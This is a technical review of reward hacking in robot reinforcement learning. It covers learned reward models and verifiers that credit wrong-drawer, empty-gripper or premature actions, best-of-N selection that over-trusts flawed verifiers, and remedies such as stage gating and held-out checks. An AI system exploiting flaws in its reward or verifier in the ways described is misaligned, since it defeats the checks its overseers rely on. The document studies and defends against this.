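*CriticHack* has no published peer review yet, and its main experiments cover only two tasks, both with a tempting wrong object. In the drawer task, the upper drawer is already partly open, and in the stacking task, half of the demonstrations used the decoy. A tidier scene or better demonstrations might produce fewer failures for training to amplify. However, Luo and colleagues chose the drawer layout for the demonstration start by a fixed rule based only on success rate, not for its wrong-object failures.

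The experiments show that this failure can happen with current reward models and provide good evidence for why. They cannot show how common it is across the tasks a household or factory robot would face. Measuring that would require a larger set of tasks and, preferably, a team with no stake in the explanation.

### Rewards that come too early

Other training experiments have found a different error, in which the reward model reports success before the robot has finished. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to judge whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. Over five training runs, the model's reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. The model often reported success when the robot had only picked up the nut, so the policy could earn the full reward without learning the harder step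 of fitting it onto the peg.

Demo2Reward addresses this by changing the wording of the instruction. A second model rewrites it up to 100 times, keeping each version that gives fewer wrong verdicts on clips from a few demonstrations. One rewritten instruction, for instance, described the nut as a grey circular object. On a task to pick up a can and place it in a bin, the model using the original instruction recognized all completed tasks but also accepted 26.1% of the clips that ended too early. With the rewritten instruction, it accepted none of those clips but recognized only 68.8% of completed tasks. These percentages come from the same three demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so they probably overstate how well the new instruction would work on fresh rollouts.

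The training results are better evidence, because the simulator measured success separately. On four Meta-World tasks, policies trained on the simulator's success signal peaked at about 60% to 80% success, and policies trained with the rewritten instructions came close on some tasks. Most other learned rewards, including RoboReward, produced few or no successes, though this could be because the policies failed to learn, not because they hacked the reward. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, policies trained with the rewritten instruction did about as well as those trained with a hand-written success test.

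Rewriting instructions this way would not necessarily prevent wrong-object failures. The negative examples are early parts of successful demonstrations, so none shows a robot completing the right action on the wrong object.

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reports a similar problem on a real Franka arm, where RoboReward struggled to distinguish near-successes from successes. The robot had to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube, with a person stepping in when necessary. Its success rate did not improve reliably with RoboReward. The study's own success detector did better, but the team may have put more effort into tuning it than into tuning RoboReward, which served as the baseline.

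### Experiments with better outcomes

Policies trained on some learned rewards have performed well. In *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (2025), a statistical filter corrects the judgments of a vision-language model. On six manipulation tasks, policies trained on these rewards completed about as many goals as policies trained on the environment's own rewards. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.8% in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, and 71 successes in 80 attempts by a real robot to insert a part.

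Robometer has other positive results. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, the robot planned with a model of its environment, and training with Robometer raised its success rate from 20% to 70%. On two simulated tasks, a version of Robometer helped policies learn two to four times as fast as a sparse reward did. Robometer also worked well when policies learned only from existing recordings, but this is an easier test because such a policy cannot explore and find new behaviour that Robometer overrates.

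These results are compatible with *CriticHack*. Liang and colleagues say that the real robot whose success rose from 20% to 85% also learned to avoid moving the wrong object. The stacking experiments show how a policy can learn this, since training with Robometer eliminated wrong stacks whenever correct ones scored higher. At 85% success, only 15% of rollouts fail. A policy that improves from 17% to 27% is a greater concern, because it still fails in 73% of rollouts, and many of those could be a new kind of failure.

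Success rates are also hard to interpret when training includes a trusted signal. *RARM* (2026) compares several learned progress rewards, including Robometer, on nine simulated tasks with five runs each. Every policy also receives the simulator's success signal. This is a sensible way to train a robot, but it cannot show what would happen if a policy were trained on the learned reward alone.

Even a high success rate does not show how the robot succeeded. Liang, Lin and colleagues report that in real-robot experiments by Tian and others, learned reward models gave too much credit to behaviour that people rejected, which was either unsafe or only looked like the task.

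### Training inside a world model

A robot can also practise in a *world model*, a neural network that generates video of what would happen after each action. This saves time on real robots but adds another source of error. The generated video may show a grasp succeeding when it would have failed in reality, and a reward model that judges the video correctly will still reward it. *WoVR* (2026) warns that training then rewards a policy for exploiting the world model's mistakes instead of making real progress.

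*VLAW* (2026) traces part of the problem to training data made up mostly of successful demonstrations, which make a world model too optimistic. To correct this, the method runs the policy on a real robot, labels each rollout as a success or failure, and retrains the world model on the results. The reward model also has a setting that adjusts how readily it classifies a rollout as successful.

*HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a second network to estimate how unreliable each generated rollout is, and reduces the influence of unreliable ones. It outperformed existing methods on the simulated LIBERO tasks. *WoVR*, which also limits how much the policy relies on faulty video, improved success on LIBERO and on several real robots. These tests took place outside the world model, so its mistakes could not have inflated the results.

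*HaWMPO* looks for signs of unreliable video, such as inconsistent depth and deviations in the robot's path, but acknowledges that these may not catch every kind of error. A more realistic world model would not solve the wrong-object problem either. A reward model like Robometer could still score a perfectly accurate video of a robot opening the upper drawer as highly as a success.

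## Choosing among candidate actions with an imperfect verifier

A verifier can also guide a robot that has finished training. In *best-of-N selection*, a fixed policy proposes N short action sequences, the verifier scores each one, and the robot executes the sequence with the highest score, then repeats the process from its new position. *DiVeR* (2026) describes the policy as proposing plausible behaviours and the verifier as choosing among them. Because the policy is fixed, any harm comes from the selection, not from learning as it did in the drawer experiments.

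To generate many candidate actions, *RoboMonkey* (2025) samples a few from the policy, fits a normal distribution to their arm movements, and draws more from that distribution with almost no extra computation. It trains its verifier on pairs of actions, where the better action is the one closer to what the demonstrator did.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a verifier scores five grasps, each with a true value of 0.5. Its errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the five scores averages about 0.62, because the top-scoring grasp usually has a large positive error. The highest score averages 0.65 with ten grasps and about 0.74 with 75, although the true value of every grasp is still 0.5.

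*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if each option's estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

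The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. For three options, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to that paper gives an average overestimate of 0.85 standard deviations if the true values are equal, 0.54 if they are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they are two apart. Errors that affect all the options equally do not change which one is chosen.

An overestimate can be harmless, as in the example, where all the candidate grasps are equally good. Overestimates do harm when bad actions receive a disproportionate share of the highest scores. Suppose 49% of candidates would succeed, 49% would fail and get a low score, and 2% would fail but get the highest score. A robot that picks the highest-scoring of N independent candidates succeeds if they include a good one and none of the overrated ones, which has a probability of 0.98ᴺ − 0.49ᴺ.

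| Candidates (N) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 49% | 88% | 82% | 55% | 22% |

Work on language models has found the same rise and fall. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves that best-of-N selection with an imperfect reward model can get worse once N is large enough. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) also describes cases where true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls before it rises. A robot selects many actions in one episode, and each affects the state in which it selects the next, so its results may follow a less regular curve.

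### Controlled errors in a simulated verifier

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), who ran the frying-pan experiment described earlier, used a simulated robot to test the effect of adding candidate actions. They ran π0.5, a VLA policy, on 60 tasks from *LIBERO-Safety*, a benchmark by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The tasks involve grasping objects safely, interacting with people, and avoiding obstacles and human hands, and the benchmark checks safety constraints at every step. Cui and colleagues left the hardest third of these tasks out of the training data.

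The policy proposed between 1 and 75 candidates at each decision. For each candidate, the verifier simulated the next five control steps and calculated

R = 0.5 · S + 0.5 · T

The safety score S is 0 if the verifier predicts no violations and falls to −1 as predicted violations accumulate. The task score T is a dense reward, whose parts depend on whether the robot already holds the object:

| Predicted change | Points if not yet holding | Points if already holding |
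|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves 8 cm closer to the object | 1 | none |
| Gripper grasps the object | 2 | none |
| Object rises 5 cm | 1 | 1 |
| Object moves 10 cm closer to its target | 1, if now held | 2 |
| Robot meets the next goal condition | 3 | 3 |

Smaller movements score proportionally less, and moving away from the object or target lowers the score. The verifier adds the simulator's sparse reward and a bonus of 1 for finishing the task, then divides the total by 5. A new grasp therefore adds 0.2 to R.

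Khattar and colleagues introduced three kinds of error into the verifier's simulation. The first added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. The other two changed the simulated physics so that the arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot always acted in the correct simulator, which the team also used to calculate the clean reward of the chosen actions. They compared the flawed verifiers with a perfect one, which selected actions by their clean reward.

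Over all 60 tasks, best-of-N selection helped a little even with the imperfect verifiers. As N rose from 1 to 75, the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task without a violation rose from 43.8% to 47.0% with the imperfect verifiers and to 49.8% with the perfect one. The share with a violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the imperfect verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one. The 2.8-point gap between the imperfect and perfect verifiers in safe completion could be due to chance, but the 4.6-point gap in violations probably is not. The table gives the results for each verifier at N = 75.

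| Verifier | Predicted reward | Clean reward | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 0.190 | 0.020 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 0.0328 | 0.0268 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 0.0310 | 0.0256 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Perfect | same as clean | not reported | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Noisy positions produced by far the largest overestimate and almost no improvement over the unaided policy. This is unsurprising, since the noise was as large as the movement that earns full credit for carrying an object. Scores also varied more under noise, so the raw overestimates are not directly comparable. With noisy positions, the overestimate was about 1.5 times the typical spread of scores among candidates, compared with about 0.25 times for each of the physics errors.

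### Tasks where more candidates made things worse

Khattar and colleagues also report groups and single tasks where large values of N did harm. They chose these examples after seeing the results, to illustrate the effect, so the examples show that it can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

The clearest group result comes from the easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy positions. As N rose from 30 to 75, the predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the clean reward fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completions fell from 16 to 10 in 50 episodes.

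An apparently larger reversal occurred on the hardest tasks involving people, when the verifier's simulated arm was too strong. Safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With 18 repetitions per task instead of ten, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. But the average predicted reward also fell, so this result does not meet the team's clearest criterion for reward hacking, that the predicted reward rises while the clean reward does not.

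Each single-task result comes from only ten episodes per N. In a soda-can handover task with noisy positions, the number of successful episodes fell from five to one as N rose from 5 to 75. A difference that large in either direction would occur by chance about 14% of the time, and that figure doesn't account for the task having been chosen for its striking result. In a banana-placement task with the weak-arm error, the robot always finished, but the number of episodes with violations rose from four at N = 5 to eight at N = 50. In the frying-pan task, the robot completed every episode safely with the perfect verifier, so the policy was proposing usable actions that the noisy verifier failed to select.

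### Unsafe actions missed or accepted

A robot can select an unsafe action because the verifier failed to predict the violation, or because the verifier predicted it and the task score outweighed the penalty. Khattar and colleagues call these *missed* and *accepted* unsafe choices. Even a perfect verifier can accept one. By the printed formula, a single violation lowers R by 0.1, so a new grasp that briefly touches an obstacle scores higher than a safe action that makes no progress. (The paper's text also says that each violation gives a safety score of −1, which would make the penalty 0.5.)

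To isolate the missed choices, the team took saved decisions from 40 tasks with noisy positions, discarded every candidate with a predicted violation, and chose the remaining candidate with the highest task score. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates.

Part of that rise may come from a difference in which decisions were counted. With five candidates, the verifier predicted a violation for every candidate at 268 decisions, and the team left those decisions out of the count. With 75 candidates, no decisions were left out. If about a quarter of these 268 difficult decisions led to a missed violation, they would account for the whole rise.

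The results for the physics errors don't have this problem, because the team counted the actions the robot chose and the number of decisions barely changed with N. Missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 with the weak-arm error and from 16 to 42 with the strong-arm error. These are few among thousands of decisions, but a single violation makes an episode unsafe. A safety filter that uses the same predictions cannot remove these missed choices.

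### Softer selection and new weights

One possible remedy is *soft best-of-N*, which samples a candidate at random, favoring higher scores, instead of always taking the highest. It chooses candidate i, with score Rᵢ, with probability proportional to exp(βRᵢ/σ), where σ is the typical spread of scores. At β = 2, a candidate that scores σ higher than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N.

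With 75 candidates, the results were modestly better:

| Verifier error | β | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

These results come from the best-performing of the four β values the team tried on the same tasks, so they probably overstate the benefit. Two of the completion rates also exceed the perfect verifier's 49.8%. This could be chance, but the score covers only the next five steps, so always maximizing it may be a poor way to finish a task even without prediction errors.

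The team also tried replacing the equal weights on safety and task progress with weights fitted to the clean reward. With the strong-arm error and soft selection, safe completions rose from 34 to 43 out of 50 on the hardest tasks involving people. But across the 57 tasks not used for fitting, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% with that error, and fell from 54.2% to 48.8% with the weak-arm error. With noisy positions, the fitted safety weight was zero, and both safe completion and violations rose. The fitted weights also changed how sharply the robot favoured high scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the balance between safety and progress.

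The experiment is also limited because the predicted and clean rewards use the same formula, so the gap between them measures errors in predicting motion, not mistakes in the formula. If the formula gave points for approaching the wrong object, both rewards would rise, and the "perfect" verifier would choose the wrong object too. Only the benchmark's separate checks of completion and safety could expose this error.

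### Planning with a reward learned from preferences

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested the opposite case, with exact predictions of motion and a learned reward that could be wrong. They trained a small neural network, the scorer, on comparisons between short clips, using the same probability formula as Christiano and colleagues. A planner then took the plan from a policy that imitated demonstrations and generated 256 variations, each 20 steps long. It weighted each plan by exp(score/λ) and executed the first action of the weighted average. A small λ means hard search, in which the highest-scoring plans dominate the average.

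The table gives the average true return on two Meta-World tasks, with successful runs in brackets. For the synthetic labels, a program compared the clips, with some random error. For the human labels, one of the authors compared the clips without seeing their true returns.

| Task and labels | Imitation policy | Hard search, true reward | Gentle search, learned reward | Hard search, learned reward |
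|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) |

On the drawer task with human labels, true return fell from 898 to 216, which matches the paper's reported maximum drop of 76%. Hard search with the true reward improved on the imitation policy, so the learned reward caused the loss. In a recorded episode, the robot pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle.

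This scorer agreed with 97% of the held-out human comparisons. But the labeller had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call, and the planner had to rank plans that were similarly close. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the decided pairs, even correctly ordered, it never opened the drawer. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels had a similar weakness. It was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return on the planner's own candidates.

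Best-of-N selection gave similar results. Taking one randomly perturbed action at each step gave a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. Choosing the best of 16 with a verifier trained on 500 comparisons lowered these to 530 and 375. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single perturbed action at every N. On a window-opening task, selection helped with every number of labels tested, so learned rewards did not always fail under hard search.

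Bakshi and Bose also proved that if the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of σ across N candidates, the true gain from choosing the top one can fall short of the predicted gain by as much as σ√(N − 1). With σ = 0.1 and N = 75, the shortfall can reach 0.86, compared with an average overestimate of 0.24 for the equally good grasps. The worst case occurs when the error is concentrated on the winning candidate.

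The safest remedy tested has someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates to estimate the scorer's error, then searches less when the error is larger. When the pairs were ranked by true return, the robot succeeded in every run on both tasks, but it earned only 86–94% of the return that the imitation policy earned without search. Labelling the planner's own behaviour raised performance more. When half of the 500 synthetic drawer comparisons came from planned episodes, hard search earned a return of 834 instead of 504. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among five scorers raised the return to 975, above the imitation policy's 898.

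These experiments used small networks in simulation, mostly with 10 runs per condition, and the only human labels for the drawer and plate tasks came from the two authors. One result bears on the independence of verifiers. When the author whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also ranked the 100 pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other author ranked them. The first set of rankings also led to success in all 10 runs after a correction for its many ties.

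## Training with the verifier inside the reward

If a learned reward scores wrong-drawer failures too highly and a verifier rejects them, an obvious fix is to train on the verifier's output, but then the verifier is no longer an independent check on the policy.

### Four ways to combine a verifier with a dense reward

An engineer can use the verifier's verdict alone as a sparse reward, or multiply it by a dense score so that only accepted rollouts receive a reward. In a stage-gated design, the engineer divides the task into stages, such as reaching, grasping, carrying and placing, and rewards a later stage only after a check confirms the earlier one. The engineer can also add the dense score to a reward for completion.

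The table applies these designs to invented rollouts of a robot that must carry a cube to a goal. The dense score depends mostly on the gripper's position, so an empty gripper at the goal scores too high.

| Rollout | Dense score | Verdict alone | Verdict × score | Gated by stages | Verdict + score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube at the goal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Cube carried halfway | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
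| Empty gripper at the goal | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Cube never touched | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every design gives the completed task the highest reward. With a yes-or-no verifier, the verdict alone and the product give every failure the same reward, so a policy that never succeeds gets no guidance from them. If the verifier returns a probability instead, small differences between failures remain. The sum does guide a policy that never succeeds, but it ranks the empty gripper above the half-finished carry. Gating ranks all four rollouts sensibly but requires a check for each stage.

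### When verifier errors are harmless

If the reward is the verdict, its average is the verifier's acceptance rate. Write p for the policy's success rate, a for the verifier's false positive rate and b for its false negative rate. The earlier formula for the acceptance rate then becomes

a + (1 − a − b)p

If the verifier's false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b are constant and add up to less than 1, the average reward rises with the true success rate, so the errors cannot change which policy is best. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, raising success from 20% to 60% raises the average reward from 0.24 to 0.52. The errors still slow learning, because the difference in average reward between two policies is only 70% of the difference in their success rates. Near 50% success, telling two policies apart takes about twice as many rollouts as it would with an error-free verifier.

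If a + b exceeds 1, the average reward falls as the success rate rises. The rule described earlier, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, rejected 85 of 88 successful drawer rollouts. If that rule were the only check, b would be 0.97, so the average reward would fall with success if the rule also accepted more than about 3% of failures.

The larger problem is that error rates usually depend on what the robot does. Suppose it can open a drawer from the side, where the camera has a clear view, or from the front, where the arm hides the drawer. The verifier rejects 10% of successes either way. From the side, the robot succeeds 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 5% of failures. From the front, it succeeds only 40% of the time, but the verifier accepts 60% of failures. The average rewards are

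- Side: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.56
- Front: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72

Training therefore favours the worse strategy, although a + b is below 1 for both. The front approach gets a higher reward whenever the verifier accepts more than a third of its failures.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections for constant error rates. The first applies the success-rate correction described earlier to each verdict R, replacing 1 or 0 with (R − a)/(1 − a − b). With the rates above, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. The second needs only the false negative rate, b, and weights accepted answers by b and rejected ones by b − 1. Both corrections only shift or rescale the verdict, so if they use the same pair of rates for all behaviour, the front approach would still score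 higher.

Cai and colleagues tested the corrections on language models, not robots, and mainly on maths problems. (They cite an earlier correction by Wang, Liu and Li for control tasks.) In one test, the simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, and 31.2% and 31.9% after training with the two corrections. Some of that improvement may come from leaving out the usual standardization of rewards within each group of answers. The corrected runs omitted it because it would cancel the corrections, but the uncorrected runs may have kept it.

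The false positive rate in this test was the same for every answer format, so no format could get extra false positives the way the front approach does. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains when the verifier's errors depend on features that also affect the model's output. In such cases, they recommend using a stronger verifier or estimating error rates separately for different kinds of answer.

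### Verifier controls in the drawer experiment

Luo and colleagues trained a verifier for their drawer task and used it in two control conditions, once as the whole reward and once multiplied by Robometer's score. The verifier is a logistic classifier that uses features from the policy's two cameras, which are separate from the camera that Robometer uses. These features describe the end of the rollout and how the scene changed from the start.

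The verifier's training set had 384 rollouts, 91 of them successful, with labels from the simulator. A fixed set covering 12 scenes supplied 96 of the rollouts, and policies from earlier development runs supplied the other 288. Some of those policies had trained on a learned reward or on earlier versions of the product. The verifier had therefore learned from failures that optimization produces, which probably made it much harder to exploit than one trained only on ordinary rollouts. Luo and colleagues froze it before the reported training runs.

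All the policies in the table began from the warm start. The gain in reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other changes are in percentage points.

| Reward | Runs | Gain in that reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | 0.061 | +8.4 ± 3.6 | +3.8 ± 3.0 |
| Verifier | 6 | 0.339 | +15.8 ± 3.6 | −1.2 ± 2.6 |
| Verifier × Robometer | 5 | 0.203 | +15.5 ± 3.6 | −0.6 ± 2.8 |

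Both rewards that included the verifier worked about as well as the simulator's own completion signal. Under the reweighting rule, wrong-object failures should not increase, because the verifier gave them an average score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for all initial rollouts. Among 20,992 rollouts from the initial policy and from policies trained on Robometer or the product, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures. The 16 with the highest verifier scores were all successes, as were the 16 with the highest product scores.

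Keeping Robometer in the reward alongside the verifier made no measurable difference. Success rates with the product of the two scores and with the verifier alone differed by 0.3 points, with an interval of about 2 points either way. In two runs with simpler drawer policies, the verifier alone led to 55 and 53 successes in 64 rollouts and the product to 56 and 52, while Robometer alone led to 4 in each. On the stacking task, where the verifier had 2,536 labels, multiplying it by LIV gave no reliable benefit either. These policies already succeeded sometimes, so they could learn from the verifier's verdict alone. A dense score might matter more for a policy that starts with no successes.

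The verifier's average score rose from 0.12 to about 0.46 while true success rose from 23% to 39%, so the scores alone would have overstated the improvement by about a factor of two. With constant error rates, the reward could not have risen faster than success, because the factor 1 − a − b is at most 1. The average score for successes, failures or both must therefore have risen during training, but the published averages do not show which. Higher scores for failures would be an early sign of exploitation, while an increase for real successes would be harmless. The simulator's measurements were needed to establish that the policy had improved.

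### Confirming the grasp before rewarding the next stage

A stage-gated reward checks the robot during the rollout instead of at the end. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, built one from 30 demonstration videos per task. A vision-language model divides each video into K stages, and a smaller network learns to recognize the current stage k, counted from 0, from recent camera images. Another network estimates the progress q within that stage, between 0 and 1. Each step earns

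(k + q)/K

or 1 if the simulator reports success.

For tasks that need a grasp, another network predicts from the images whether the gripper has a stable hold, and the stage cannot advance past grasping until the network detects one. Suppose a task has the four stages of reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. Without this check, an empty gripper that has moved most of the way to the goal might appear to be 90% through the carrying stage and earn (2 + 0.9)/4, or about 0.73, per step. With the check, it stays in the grasping stage and earns at most 0.5.

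When Yang and colleagues removed the check on two Meta-World tasks, robots often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. The rest of the reward stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the check prevents a real exploit.

Two other safeguards deal with images unlike the demonstrations. One resets the stage to 0 when a network trained to reconstruct familiar images reconstructs the current ones poorly. The other shifts the progress estimate towards that of the most similar demonstration images, and sets it to zero if the scene is too unfamiliar. These safeguards may also withhold reward from a valid method that no demonstration shows, such as pushing a can instead of lifting it.

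Yang and colleagues trained policies with a learned reward on 14 simulated tasks, with four runs per task. On two ManiSkill tasks, pulling and pushing a cube, the best checkpoints succeeded 96% and 94% of the time, about the same as with the human-written dense rewards. On PickCube, the only one of the three that requires a grasp, they succeeded 63% of the time. Policies trained there with the human-written reward, which reads the cube's position directly, succeeded 96% of the time, and those trained with the sparse reward succeeded 1% of the time.

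The grasp check leaves other loopholes. As described, it tests whether the gripper holds something securely, but not whether that is the right object. A robot near the end of the last stage also earns almost 1 per step, so if success ends the episode, the hovering problem described earlier returns. Yang and colleagues only scored recorded videos of a real robot and did not train one with the reward. The reward stayed low on the failures they show, but no policy had been trained to make those failures look like successes.

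### Adding a dense score to a completion reward

Fang and colleagues used DenseReward to supplement a reward for completing the task. In the simulated LIBERO tasks, this reward was 1, and the policy also received a small multiple of DenseReward's progress score after every five actions. They chose the multiple so that the progress rewards for a full episode total at most 1. Without discounting, a completed rollout therefore returns at least as much as any failed one.

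This limit is a sensible safeguard against lingering, but a robot that often fails the final placement can still get more reward by waiting near the goal than by attempting the placement, as in the earlier hovering example.

Fang and colleagues evaluated the LIBERO policies over 500 trials per checkpoint and describe the results as competitive with or better than those from training on the completion signal alone. They then trained on a real Franka arm with DSRL, a method that leaves a pretrained policy's weights fixed and learns which random noise to feed it. Ordinary DSRL gives a reward of −1 per step until the task is complete. The modified version adds the progress score to each step's reward, so a step with a score of 0.95 receives −0.05 instead of −1. Unlike Robometer's recipe, it does not use the reward model to determine when the task is complete.

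The robot stacked cups successfully in 60% of trials with ordinary DSRL and in 80% with DenseReward added. Its success rate at putting a ball in a basket rose from 40% to 70%. Each policy had ten trials per task, so the gains are two more successes at stacking cups and three more at putting the ball in the basket.

With only ten trials, the results are consistent with a large improvement or with none. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −19 to 52 percentage points for the cups and from −12 to 60 for the ball. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 63% of the time for the cups, 37% for the ball, and 19% for both tasks combined. Detecting a true rise from 60% to 80% with reasonable reliability would take about 80 trials per policy.

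Training also used few rollouts, about 20 for the cups and 10 for the ball. A few lucky or unlucky ones could have changed what the policy learned, and measuring how much would require repeated training runs.

### Holding out a second verifier

When a verifier supplies the reward, a high score from it shows that training increased the reward, but not that the robot can do the task. In the drawer experiment, the simulator served as a second verifier, and the improvement measured there was less than half of what the first verifier's scores implied. Without the simulator, an engineer could not have known whether the robot had improved at the task at all.

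The second verifier should also differ in what it counts as success. Luo and colleagues used the same simulator definition of success to label the verifier's training data and to score the final results, and that definition accepts a rollout even if it opens both drawers. Under verifier-only training, such successes rose by 2.9 points (± 2.2), almost a fifth of the total gain in success. The team found them only because it also measured how far the upper drawer had moved. The simulated experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues have the same limitation, because they used the simulator's success test both in the reward and to measure the result. Reusing such a test is less worrying than reusing a camera-based verifier, because it rarely misreads a position, but it cannot detect violations of a condition that its author left out.

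In simulation, a second check of this kind takes little extra work. On hardware, a person usually has to label the rollouts, and every label kept for the final check is one fewer for training the verifier. If judging a video takes 30 seconds, the drawer verifier's 384 labels would take about three hours, while labelling all 5,040 rollouts of one training run would take 42. Several training runs can also share one verifier. However, most of the 384 labelled rollouts came from policies that had already been trained, so a team without a simulator would first have to train and run such policies on the robot.

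The held-out check can be smaller. False positives appear only among rollouts that the training verifier accepted, so a person can watch a random sample of those. If none of 60 is a failure, the share of failures among accepted rollouts is probably below 5%. Cai and colleagues instead rechecked a sample of rejected answers, which helps estimate false negatives but would miss every exploit. The 60 rollouts have to come from the final policy, so the team must save some of its labelling until training is over. If it then adds those labels to the verifier's training set and trains again, it needs a fresh sample.

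Robot time can cost more than labelling. For the cup task, testing two policies with 80 trials each would take 160 trials, about eight times the number of rollouts used in training. That is a lot for a small laboratory, but without the trials it cannot tell whether the dense score helped. For a task that a team will train many times, instruments may be the better investment. A position sensor on each drawer would label every trial automatically, including those where the robot opened the wrong drawer, but it would not help with stacking cups.
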